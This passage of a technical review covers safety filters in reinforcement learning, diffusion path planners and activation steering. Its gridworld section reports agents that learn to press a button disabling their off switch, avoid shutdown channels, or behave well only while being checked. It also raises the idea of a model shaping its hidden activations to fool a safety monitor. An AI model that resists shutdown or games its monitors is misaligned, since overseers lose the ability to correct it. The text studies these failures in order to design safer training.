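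A penalty can also make results worse. In navigation, A2C scored −19.5 with no penalty and −56.1 with a reward penalty of λ = 2, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode. Even on the pendulum, raising the reward penalty from λ = 0.5 to λ = 2 lowered the score from −24.6 to −156.4. Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the environment version without a remedy to be a strong choice when λ is hard to tune.

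### Robots trained to work with a filter

The two recent designs that deliberately keep their filters on after training, from September and October 2026, apply the theorem's recipe to legged robots without a correction penalty.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The designers first train a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one that it estimates to be safe, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. The task policies then learn with the filters on, by playing against each other and sometimes against earlier versions.

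The paper extends the theorem to such games. With perfect filters, if neither player can gain by changing policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This is because a perfect filter would pass the new policy's actions unchanged. The result doesn't cover an opponent that uses an unsafe policy.

In simulation, the filter-trained policy won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56% for the best of eight alternatives. It still committed violations in 10% of games, so the learned filter did not guarantee safety. Four of the alternatives had trained without the filter and used it only during the matches. The filter made all four safer, but none won more than 54% of its games. In a version where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter reduced one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46%, while the filter-trained policy won 77.5%.

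The real robot then played against a human, with ten trials in each role. It reached the line in seven trials as attacker and stopped the human in seven as defender. The next-best method succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. The simulation gives much stronger evidence because the real robot ran so few trials.

*FAITH* trains the filter and the task policy together. The filter is a network that adds a correction to the policy's proposed action. It learns to keep the correction small while avoiding actions that a safety critic predicts will cause harm. On the Circle task in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, the resulting policy scored 19.2 and was always safe. When the experimenters instead trained the task policy alone and added the filter afterwards, the score fell to 9.0 and the safety rate to 98.4%.

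Training with the filter mattered less for a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. *FAITH* kept it out of these areas in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.4% for an unfiltered policy, and achieved 97% of that policy's return. But a barrier filter added to the unfiltered policy did almost as well. It was safe in 99.7% of episodes, with the same return to within 0.2%. This filter changed the walking command the policy received, not its joint movements, so the policy was still doing what it had learned to do.

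In another test, the experimenters pushed the humanoid, sometimes so hard that it couldn't both keep its balance and stay clear of the protected area. In those cases the robot fell away from the area, which counts as safe under the paper's definition. It stayed out in 85.5% of episodes, about one percentage point more often than with the best barrier filter, but earned a lower return.

*Turning Safety into Competence* says its policy learns to "cooperate with the filter", meaning that it chooses tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The reward includes no penalty for overrides, so training discourages only those that make winning less likely. The paper reports that feints and sudden stops appeared earlier in training with the filter, and attributes this to the filter braking or steadying the robot whenever it approached danger. A policy trained this way may rely on the filter for some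 of its braking, as the docking spacecraft did. Neither paper tests its finished policy with the filter off, so it is unknown how much of the skill depends on the filter.

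## Gridworld agents that avoid being overridden

A policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it, as the drone and spacecraft policies did. It may also learn to influence when the filter acts, which is called filter gaming. Whether gaming benefits the policy depends on how the learning algorithm treats the difference between proposed and executed actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyzed this for four learning rules and tested them in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

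### When the system executes a different action

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and the discount γ. The system always executes the action that the policy picks. Langlois and Everitt add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

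A safety filter is one example. If the cart is at x = 0.5 behind a filter with α = 2, and its policy always proposes a speed of 3, then P_A assigns probability 1 to a speed of 1. The model also covers a human who interrupts the agent, or a damaged motor. P_A can depend on the whole policy, not only on the current proposal, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy itself. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who tries to interpret a network's hidden activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

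When overrides reduce an agent's reward, the agent can gain by avoiding them in two ways. It can steer the environment towards states where overrides are rarer or less restrictive, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also adopt a policy that the supervisor overrides less in the agent's current state, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. It might choose actions that don't trigger a constraint, or develop internal activations that look harmless. Despite the names, the resulting behaviour can be what the designer wants, for example when the agent avoids overrides by proposing only safe actions.

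### Four learning rules and an off switch

The off-switch task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). An agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone.

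The direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). Without interruptions, an agent therefore earns 42 by the direct route and 38 by pressing the button. But an interrupted agent ends with −100, so the direct route is worth (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average. An agent that ignores interruptions should go straight to the goal, while one that accounts for them should press the button, because 38 is better than −29.

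Three of the four rules learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after the system executes action a in state s. At each step, they move this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. All three record the executed action as a. They differ in which action they use for a′.

Q-learning updates its estimate using the action with the highest estimate in s′, whether or not the system will execute it. At the interrupting square, that action is to keep walking, so the chance of an interruption does not affect the estimate. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided the system executes every action in every state infinitely often.

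Virtual Sarsa draws the action a′ from the agent's own policy, so its update again leaves out overrides. Under similar conditions, it converges to the same policy as Q-learning.

Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system actually executes in s′. Half the time, that action is the interruption, which lowers the estimate for the direct route and makes the button look better. The rule accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, where it picks the action with the highest estimate. It therefore creates an incentive to steer the environment but not to disguise the policy. In some environments, no policy satisfies the rule's equations, so learning has no solution to converge to.

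Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy, measure the total reward of each, and move towards the better ones, without estimating the value of individual actions. Any override that changes the total reward therefore affects what the policy learns, so both incentives apply.

### The off switch and the whisky

In a second task from Leike and colleagues, a flask of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent acts at random most of the time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* gives a return of 44 for walking around the flask and about 1 for walking through it. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, where random moves do less harm, so they biased the random moves away from the goal.

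The table shows which way the trained policies were most likely to go at their first opportunity to choose.

| Learning rule | Next action used in learning | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest estimate | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one the system executes | Yes | No |
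| Evolution strategies | none | Yes | No |

For each rule, all the final policies behaved the same way. During training, though, some virtual Sarsa runs on the off-switch task alternated between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

No learning rule produces the behavior its designer wants in both tasks, because the interruption and the drunken randomness both override the agent's chosen actions. An agent trained with a rule that ignores overrides skips the button, since pressing it only lengthens the route, and drinks the whisky for the 5 points. An agent trained with a rule that accounts for overrides learns that interruption and whisky both reduce its reward, so it avoids both. The designer wants the agent to accept a supervisor's overrides but avoid damaging itself, and the learning rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

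The designer can make Q-learning handle the two tasks differently by choosing which action to record in each. If the whisky task records the proposed action instead of the executed one, the random moves count as part of the environment's response, so Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. It can still ignore the off switch if that task records executed actions. This works only for overrides that depend on what the policy proposes in the current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy.

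Most of the filter training described so far, including the drone study, records the proposed action. Oh and colleagues likewise treat the filter as part of the environment. With this setup, even Q-learning accounts for the filter, and a policy can benefit from avoiding corrections that reduce its reward.

Leike and colleagues had instead expected agents to avoid being overridden if they used on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are currently following, but not if they used off-policy ones such as Q-learning. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and leaves the switch alone, so that distinction doesn't predict the result. In a third experiment, where a supervisor judged the agent through an imperfect simulation, only evolution strategies learned to behave well during the check and differently afterwards.

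### A filter that blocks the same action every time

The off switch is a poor model of a minimally invasive filter because it stops the agent completely and acts at random. The filter makes the smallest correction it can and blocks the same unsafe action every time.

The size of the correction affects how much an agent gains by avoiding it. The cart whose reward for reaching x = 0.99 shrinks with every step takes 19 steps to get there from x = 0.4 behind the barrier filter with α = 2, but only two without a filter. If it could press a button to disable the filter, doing so would raise its return as long as the detour took fewer than 17 steps. With a perfect filter, it would gain nothing by pressing the button. So a filter that makes minimal corrections can still reward gaming if it is too strict. Even a perfect filter is worth disabling if the reward is higher beyond the wall.

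Blocking an action every time matters more, because it violates a condition of the proof about Q-learning. In the off-switch task, the agent gets through the corridor half the time, so Q-learning can estimate the value of walking on. The cart's filter never executes a speed of 3 at x = 0.4, so Q-learning gets no data on what that speed would earn there, and its estimate stays at the starting value.

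If all the estimates start at 0, the highest one at x = 0.4 is for the slow filtered route, which earns 0.83. Q-learning then chooses the button whenever the detour is short enough, as empirical Sarsa would. If the estimates start at 1, Q-learning keeps proposing 3 and leaves the button alone. A neural network would extrapolate a value for the blocked speed from other states and actions, and the outcome would depend on that value. Langlois and Everitt note that ordinary random exploration doesn't ensure that the system executes every action. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Q-learning will ignore a strict safety filter.

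There is a little evidence that the kind of intervention matters. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learner that can switch off a supervisor who interrupts its reward. At one reward level, all five seeds in each group labelled "STOP" frequently switched the supervisor off, while the learners in the groups labelled "correction" almost never did. The paper also calculates that, in its training world, switching off the supervisor is advantageous when the reward for serving the supervisor's request is less than about 0.82 times the learner's own reward. Five seeds at one reward level can't establish that milder corrections are generally safer, but the result agrees with the cart example.

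### From tables to policy gradients

The first three rules in these experiments store a separate number for every combination of state and action. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly use policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. Langlois and Everitt did not prove anything about how these methods respond to overrides, so extending their result to language models is an inference.

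An argument for extending the result to policy-gradient methods is that, if the algorithm records the proposed action and the filter then acts as part of the environment, an accurate policy gradient points towards higher reward in the filtered system. The gradient then reflects how overrides affect reward, as evolution strategies do, and how anything the policy does to prevent them affects it.

Two experiments with small neural networks support this. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, on the off-switch task, and it learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after a code change made it learn from the executed action. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

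In the other, more recent experiment, Hudson (2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*) trained 64 actor-critic agents in each of several versions of a similar task. Two squares each had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down, and each had its own button. One square represented an approved channel for shutdown, and in most versions the agent could simply refuse its signals. The value of the goal fell by 5% per step, so avoiding one of these squares was worth a detour of up to about 44 steps.

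When Hudson's standard agents could refuse, most did, and only 10.9% pressed the button for the approved channel. When they couldn't refuse, 62.5% pressed it, rising to 79.7% if the other square was already off. Preventing one way of avoiding shutdown had made the agents more likely to use another. But Hudson had first trained them on example routes, some of which included the buttons. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning favoured pressing the button when refusal was impossible, but not that the agents would have discovered it unaided.

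Hudson's remedy changes the reward but keeps the learning rule. Each action earns the return that the agent's critic predicts if the agent refuses shutdown, plus a fixed bonus for accepting shutdown. Pressing the button then brings no benefit and takes time, the same comparison Q-learning makes between 42 and 38. With this reward, agents accepted shutdown in 89.1% and 92.2% of runs in the two settings, close to the 90% in which a signal arrived. They pressed the button in 3.1% and 0% of runs.

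*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward meets all five of the usual criteria for accepting shutdown if the agent maximises the discounted sum of that reward over time. The proof does not cover Hudson's agents, because they maximise only the immediate reward (γ = 0) and rely on the critic's predictions to account for the future. Applying the remedy to a safety filter would be harder, because the critic would have to predict what each action would earn with the filter off, and safe training provides no experience of that.

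However, policy gradients do not find the best response to every kind of override. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and several other algorithms on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the system favoured the options to which the policy gave low probability. Evolution strategies learned to exploit this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa did not, and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE did slightly worse, at −0.54. No sensible filter would invert a policy's preferences like this, though.

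Action aliasing also limits what a policy can learn when a filter acts. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) makes this point about filters that replace the action completely. Gaming would have to develop mainly through earlier actions, such as walking to the button, because the learner can still measure how those actions affect later reward. For minimally invasive filters, Markgraf and colleagues analyze only methods that follow directly from the policy-gradient theorem, and they exclude PPO, a common choice for language models.

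Some language-model training resembles Q-learning instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) proves that a model trained this way ignores later changes to its actions. There, the changes come from conversation partners who reinterpret what the model writes, but the same reasoning would apply to a filter that played no part in producing the training pairs, because the model would have no opportunity to learn from the filter's corrections.

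In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) extend the claim to standard reinforcement learning, but they assume that training finds the best policy for the unmodified process. This assumption is the point in dispute, and the A2C agents that pressed the button are evidence against it. Hudson also tested language models, but only by changing their instructions, so those results don't show what training would do.

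For an activation-level filter, the second incentive is more worrying. The filter reads the hidden state z, and training can change how the model computes z. A model could therefore earn more reward by producing hidden states that the classifier scores as safe, without changing its answers. This possibility fits Langlois and Everitt's remark about a supervisor who reads hidden activations, but their gridworld learners have no hidden activations to change. Testing for it requires training a network against a monitor that reads its activations.

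## Path-generating diffusion models that get stuck on a constraint

Researchers have also put barrier filters inside generative models that plan a robot's path. The filter corrects the path while the model is still generating it. This can keep every point outside the obstacles but still leave the path disconnected.

A diffusion model builds a path by removing noise. In the maze tests described below, a path is a list of 384 positions for the robot to pass through in order. The model starts with positions scattered randomly over the maze. A neural network trained on recorded paths then moves all the positions a little at each of 256 denoising steps, until they form a path from the start to the goal.

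*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats each point of the path as a separate system. The point's position is the state, denoising steps serve as time, and the network's update is the proposed action. At every step, the filter picks the update closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition db/dt ≥ −αb. Some points start inside an obstacle, where b is negative, so the condition forces b to rise.

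Under this condition alone, a point inside an obstacle may approach the boundary without ever reaching it, as the cart approached its wall from the safe side. The 2023 proof relied on the randomness of denoising to carry the point across. The conference version, *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sets the filter's target to b = 0.01 instead of 0. With α = 1, a point at the centre of an obstacle, where b = −1, then crosses the boundary within ln 101 ≈ 4.6 units of time.

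### How a safe path breaks

Suppose the training data came from a maze without obstacles, and someone then adds a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1. The network's path runs straight through the disc's centre, with points 0.02 apart. The nearest safe position is the disc's left edge for a point just left of the centre, and the right edge for its neighbour just right of the centre. If the filter moves each point as little as possible, the two neighbours end up 2 apart, a hundred times the normal spacing. Both points are safe, but a robot that drives straight from one to the other hits the obstacle.

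Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. It resembles the resting points that filters create for robots on a floor, but the fault is harder to see because only the path as a whole is wrong. The model would place each trapped point inside the obstacle, so the edge is the best safe position for that point.

The same correction would not break a path that passes 0.3 above the disc's centre, because its points would spread out along the top of the disc with gaps of at most about 0.07. But the points start as noise, so one may approach the disc from above and its neighbour from below. Once a point is safe, the basic filter never lets it enter the obstacle, even early in denoising, when its position is still mostly noise. A robot could eventually slide around from the underside, but a path point has only the remaining denoising steps to do so.

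The shape of the safe set determines whether nearest-point corrections can push neighbouring points apart. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and moving two points to their nearest positions in such a set never increases the distance between them. The space below a flat roof is convex, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding of no local traps when walking robots had to stay below a roof. However, their rule for choosing a filter says that convex *obstacles* with convex unions create no traps. A disc, which is convex but has a non-convex space around it, is a counterexample.

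### Two definitions of a local trap

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the points of the finished path. The 2025 version of *SafeDiffuser* defines a local trap as a point pₖ with

b(pₖ) = 0 and ‖pₖ − pₖ₋₁‖ > δ,

where δ is a chosen threshold. The point is on the boundary, and there is a jump between it and the previous point.

*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) keeps the jump in its definition but drops the condition on b. It shows a path that a filter has broken by acting too early or too strongly, with the broken ends clear of the obstacle. The older definition misses this failure. That definition also fits the 2025 filter poorly, because a filter that aims for b = 0.01 holds points at about 0.01 rather than 0. The published trap rates presumably allow some tolerance.

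The wider definition counts any large jump, even one the filter didn't cause, and it can count a slight zigzag in a path that still reaches the goal. Neither definition counts a smooth path that stops short of the goal.

### Relaxing the constraint until late in generation

Nobody executes a half-finished path, so it doesn't matter if its points pass through an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues use this freedom in two ways.

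The relaxed filter can violate the barrier condition, but with a penalty. In the maze, the penalty is so small for most of the denoising process that the filter hardly acts, and the condition becomes strict in the last ten steps. The time-varying filter instead makes the obstacle grow during denoising. An elliptical obstacle has 0.7% of its full area ten steps before the end, half with five steps left, and 99.3% at the end. By then the points on the path have mostly lined up, so neighbouring points tend to meet the obstacle from the same side.

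The 2023 version also ran 50 extra denoising steps after the usual 256, so that the strict constraint would not interfere with ordinary denoising. It illustrated the remedies with pictures of paths but gave no trap rates. The 2025 version dropped the extra steps and measured the traps over 100 runs with two obstacles. In the table, "lowest b" is the worst value across all runs, and "robust" is the filter with no relaxation.

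| Filter | Lowest b | Task score | Runs with a trapped point | Runs with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.983 | 1.598 ± 0.174 | not reported | not reported |
| Robust | 0.010 | 1.519 ± 0.330 | 100% | 100% |
| Relaxed | 0.010 | 1.557 ± 0.289 | 46% | 17% |
| Time-varying | 0.003 | 1.543 ± 0.303 | 47% | 21% |
| Relaxed, applied only in the last ten steps | 0.010 | 1.527 ± 0.291 | 39% | 8% |

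Relaxation roughly halved the trap rate. Xiao and colleagues list the relaxed and time-varying filters as free of local traps, but their own measurements contradict this.

In the paper's tests, applying the filter only at the last step could leave points inside an obstacle, and the filter needed at least three steps.

The robust filter trapped points in every run but lowered the score by only 5%. The score comes from a simulated robot that follows the plan and earns reward for time spent near the goal, so its controller can probably get across many of the breaks in the path. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between the points to a separate, lower-level filter. Without that filter, a good score and a positive b at every point don't show that the robot crosses a break safely.

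Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SafeDiffuser*, extend the time-varying constraint to several robots that plan together, and add further barriers against deadlock.

### Building the path first and filtering it second

Yang and colleagues attribute the traps to the stage at which filtering starts. *SafeDiffuser* applies its constraint while the path is still scattered noise, when neighbouring points are far apart and need very different corrections. Their planner first generates a complete path without filtering, then corrects it.

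The planner uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to finished paths. In the maze, the prediction phase is a single large step. The correction phase then takes up to 256 smaller steps. In these, the network keeps refining the path, and the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition, which is relaxed at first. The network's velocity fades to zero towards the end, which stops the path from drifting.

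They compared the designs over 100 runs, using the wider definition of a trap and their own reruns of *SafeDiffuser*.

| Planner and filter | Lowest b | Task score | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no filter | −0.825 | 1.572 ± 0.288 | 0% |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 1.435 ± 0.502 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 1.442 ± 0.451 | 72% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 1.506 ± 0.405 | 69% |
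| Flow matching, robust filter from the start | 0.010 | 1.138 ± 0.556 | 100% |
| Flow matching, relaxed filter from the start | 0.010 | 1.401 ± 0.429 | 12% |
| Two phases, no filter | −0.904 | 1.632 ± 0.003 | 0% |
| SafeFlowMatcher without relaxation | 0.010 | 1.622 ± 0.065 | 2% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 1.632 ± 0.003 | 0% |

The filter clearly causes the traps, since adding it to the diffusion planner raises the trap rate from 0% to 100% without changing the weights. Among the flow-matching planners, starting from a finished path matters more than relaxing the constraint. It cuts the trap rate from 100% to 2% even when the constraint is strict throughout. With both remedies, the filter does not lower the score.

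The relaxed and time-varying versions of *SafeDiffuser* look much worse here than in their own paper (72% and 69%, compared with 46% and 47%). The wider definition must account for some of the difference, but Yang and colleagues also retrained the model, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The time-varying filter's small violation may come from its schedule, if they kept it, because an obstacle that stops growing at 99.3% allows b to fall to about −0.007.

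With six constraints instead of two, *SafeDiffuser* had traps in all 100 runs. *SafeFlowMatcher* had none, no matter how Yang and colleagues divided the 256 steps between its phases.

The method's trap rate was not zero under every setting. With only four correction steps, 17% of runs had traps, which were small zigzags along the obstacle on paths that still reached the goal. Yang and colleagues attribute these to overcorrection in large steps. The cart passes its wall for the same reason when its computer updates too slowly. Their main speed comparison, 0.023 seconds per path against 1.208 for *SafeDiffuser*, uses this four-step setting. Sixteen steps eliminated the traps and took 0.078 seconds. Replacing the exact formula for the correction with a numerical solver brought the trap rate at 256 steps to 13%, and one very aggressive barrier setting raised it to 50%.

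The safety guarantee also needs care. Their theorem says that a point whose b is D below the required margin reaches it within a time of

D^(1−ρ) / (ε(1−ρ))

after the constraint becomes strict, where ε and ρ set how hard the filter pushes. The maze experiments used ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. For a point near the centre of an obstacle, the bound is then about 20, but in the theorem's units the whole correction phase lasts 1. The safe results at this setting are therefore an experimental finding, not a consequence of the theorem. With ε halved to 0.25, the lowest b fell to −0.101.

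A poor first prediction can also make the final path fail. In a task where a robot arm stacks blocks, a path generated with one prediction step and 999 correction steps failed, while one generated with 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps succeeded.

### Barriers that emerge, and filters that choose another route

*EB-MBD* (Mishra and Manchester, 2025) introduces the barrier gradually in a planner that has no trained network. At each step, the planner simulates many random variations of the current plan and moves towards their weighted average. Plans that score better get more weight, and plans that break the constraint get none. In a crowded space nearly every variation breaks the constraint, so the average is unreliable.

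Their remedy adds the cost −μ·log(b + c) to each plan. The offset c starts large, so that almost every plan is allowed, and shrinks to zero. The weight μ sets how strongly the cost pushes plans away from the boundary. The remedy is not a minimally invasive filter, because the cost changes plans that are already safe.

Over 50 runs in a plane with obstacles, the ordinary planner ended an average of 4.36 units from its goal, while the new one ended 0.23 units away. Moving each plan to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint left an average distance of 4.85, or 3.82 when the constraint was tightened gradually, so relaxation alone was not enough to make minimal correction work here. These figures don't measure local traps, and the main problem was the shortage of valid samples. The schedule also matters, because if c shrinks too late, the boundary can move past the current plan and leave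 it stuck inside the obstacle.

*ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the constraint during generation, but proves that every point is safe after any number of steps, even one. It defines b as the distance to the obstacle's edge, counted as negative inside the obstacle. Moving a point from inside towards the nearest edge then raises b by exactly the distance moved, so the filter can compute the whole correction at once. On navigation, walking and robot-arm tasks, the planner was at least 20 times faster than other planners with safety guarantees. With one step, the method moves each point of a finished path to the nearest safe position, which is the operation that split the path through the disc. The theorem does not limit the distance between neighbouring points.

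When an obstacle blocks a whole route, it may be better to take another. Zhang, Li and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, point out that correcting the path point by point can leave it safe but far from the goal. Their planner has a latent vector, a short list of numbers that selects among kinds of path, such as passing above or below an obstacle. A barrier filter first makes the smallest change to this vector that raises the safety of the path's least safe point fast enough. A second filter then corrects any remaining violations in the path itself.

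In the disc example, suppose the vector is a single number z that sets the height of a straight path. The worst point on the path lies directly above or below the disc's centre, where b = z² − 1. The filter raises or lowers the whole path, without breaking it, until z is 1 or −1. It fails only at z = 0, where a small change in either direction brings no first-order improvement. Zhang and colleagues' recovery theorem applies only when there are no such points. They report that the two stages together reach the goal more often than path-level filters and need smaller corrections.

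### From paths to hidden states

These planners show that a minimally invasive filter can create stuck points inside a neural network's generation process as well as in a physical machine. Their constraints are known shapes, whereas BarrierSteer uses boundaries learned from labelled text. Most of the filters also act directly on the path, so a point that is safe during the computation is also safe in the output. In a language model, later layers still have to turn a corrected hidden state into words. *Latent Barrier Steering* is closer to the language-model case because it changes an internal vector, but it still measures safety by decoding the path and calculating its distance from known obstacles.

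The path can tear this way only if the boundary of the safe set is curved. A single linear probe gives a flat boundary and a convex safe set, so moving two hidden states to their nearest safe positions can't move them farther apart, a guarantee that is lost with a curved classifier.

Relaxing the constraint early would be harder in text. A planner can revise all 384 points until the last step, but a language model normally finalizes each token before it computes the next.

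One mechanism that does carry over is that the network computes its next update from the corrected state. Yang and colleagues measured how far each filter shifted the distribution of finished paths compared with the same planner without the filter. The shift was 0.229 for *SafeDiffuser* and 0.061 for *SafeFlowMatcher*. Under *SafeDiffuser*, even parts of the path that had never violated the constraint moved considerably, which Yang and colleagues attribute to early corrections feeding into later steps. A correction that is minimal at each step can therefore have a large effect on the finished output.

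The experiments offer no evidence on filter dependence or filter gaming, because the trained planners all learned without a filter.

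## Do steered language models overshoot or push back?

After steering changes a hidden state, later layers and tokens can respond to the change. In one set of experiments on models with fixed weights, the average hidden state overshot its target before settling near it. In another set, a large model sometimes broke off a steered answer and returned to the user's question. Steering was always on in both sets, so neither directly tests a filter that acts only when necessary.

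### Three ways to correct an error

Many machines use proportional, integral and derivative (PID) control, which corrects an error in three ways. Suppose a controller has to hold the cart at x = 0.5 while a draught adds 0.1 to its speed. The error is the target position minus the actual one.

Proportional control sets the speed to a multiple of the current error. With a multiple of 1, the cart comes to rest at x = 0.6, where the controller's speed of −0.1 cancels the draught. It can't rest at 0.5, because the error there is zero and the controller wouldn't counter the draught. Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error.

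Integral control adds a multiple of the sum of all past errors. This sum keeps changing until the error is zero, which removes the gap. But if the cart starts to the left of 0.5, the sum grows until the cart reaches the target and keeps pushing the cart afterwards. The sum can shrink only while the cart is beyond the target, so the cart overshoots.

Derivative control responds to how fast the error is changing. When the error is shrinking quickly, it reduces the push before the cart arrives.

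### Layers as time steps

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to steering by treating a model's layers as time steps. The error at a layer is the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of texts, one with the wanted property and one without it. Several common methods are proportional controllers because they add a multiple of this error to the hidden state.

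For small differences, the average error e at layer k follows

e(k + 1) = A·(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k),

where u is the steering vector and A describes how much of a difference the layer passes on. The disturbance w arises because individual texts differ from the average and because layers don't respond in exact proportion to their input.

In the simplest case, the error e is a single number that starts at 1, with A = 0.9 and w = 0.1. Without steering, the error stays at 1. A proportional controller that subtracts half the error at every layer brings it down to 0.18. Subtracting the whole error still leaves 0.1, because the next layer adds w again. If the controller subtracts twice the error, the error eventually settles at about 0.05, but it first alternates between positive and negative, starting with 1, −0.8 and 0.82.

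Adding 0.2 times the sum of past errors to the half-strength controller removes the steady-state error. The error falls to 0.55, then 0.17, crosses zero at the third layer, and reaches −0.31 at the fifth before returning towards zero.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the same pattern in a 150-layer Llama 3 model with random weights and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small trained model. They tracked how much of the error at each layer still pointed in the direction of the initial error. Under proportional control, it fell and then levelled off above zero. With the integral term, it dipped far below zero and then settled close to zero. The derivative term made the dip much smaller.

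These curves are better evidence than the paper's theorems. The overshoot theorem assumes that the controllers with and without the derivative term reach the layer before the peak in the same state, which they generally wouldn't. In the one-number example, a derivative gain of 0.2 reduces the dip only from 0.31 to 0.30.

The proof that integral steering is stable has a sign error, and the result is false as stated. If each layer multiplies the error by −0.5, an integral gain of 0.1 with no proportional term meets the paper's condition, but the error eventually grows by about 3% per layer. This case may not arise in real models, because their errors at different layers point in roughly the same direction when there is no steering.

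### Less toxic text

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on text by having two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. A classifier and a language model acting as judge rated the continuations. The table shows the percentage rated toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Steering | Gemma 2 2B, classifier | Gemma 2 2B, judge | Llama 3 8B, classifier | Llama 3 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
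| None | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| Proportional, vectors from unsteered layers | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Proportional, vectors allow for earlier steering | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
| PID | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

PID steering cut toxicity about eightfold in both models by the classifier's ratings, and by factors of 4.6 and 3.4 by the judge's. The simplest proportional steering, which used vectors from unsteered layers, achieved about four fifths of PID's total reduction. Calculating each layer's vector after steering the earlier layers lowered toxicity a little more. PID's further gain on the classifier was about as large as the standard deviation between runs.

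PID steering slightly degraded both models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, rose by 9% for Gemma and 6% for Llama on a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences.

Further tests on Gemma link the toxicity results to the control theory. Toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. Toxicity rose again at some high integral gains, especially without a proportional term, but a small derivative term prevented this. Instability across layers can therefore affect what a model writes.

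The overshoot happens once, across the layers, and in an average over many texts, so it isn't chattering. The feedback also ends before the model writes anything, because the experimenters compute the vectors from training texts and keep them fixed during generation. A filter without an integral term has no stored sum of errors to carry it past its target, but corrections that are too strong can still make the error swing from layer to layer.

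### A loop from token to token

Steering can oscillate between tokens only if there is a loop in which steering one token affects whether the filter steers the next. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built such a loop in *Right Token, Right Time* and warn that these loops can oscillate or drift. Their method adds the same vector to the hidden state at only some tokens. A score s measures how closely the hidden state matches the wanted behavior, in standard deviations from its average. The probability of steering rises as s falls. The rule also keeps a running average over roughly the last five tokens, so a lasting drop gets more steering than a brief one.

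Their analysis uses a simplified model of the score. Without its random noise, it is

s(next) = φs + (1 − φ)s₀ + gm,

where m is 1 if the method steers the current token and 0 if it doesn't. Here φ is the share of the score that carries over to the next token, s₀ is the level it would settle at without steering, and g is how far steering one token raises the next score.

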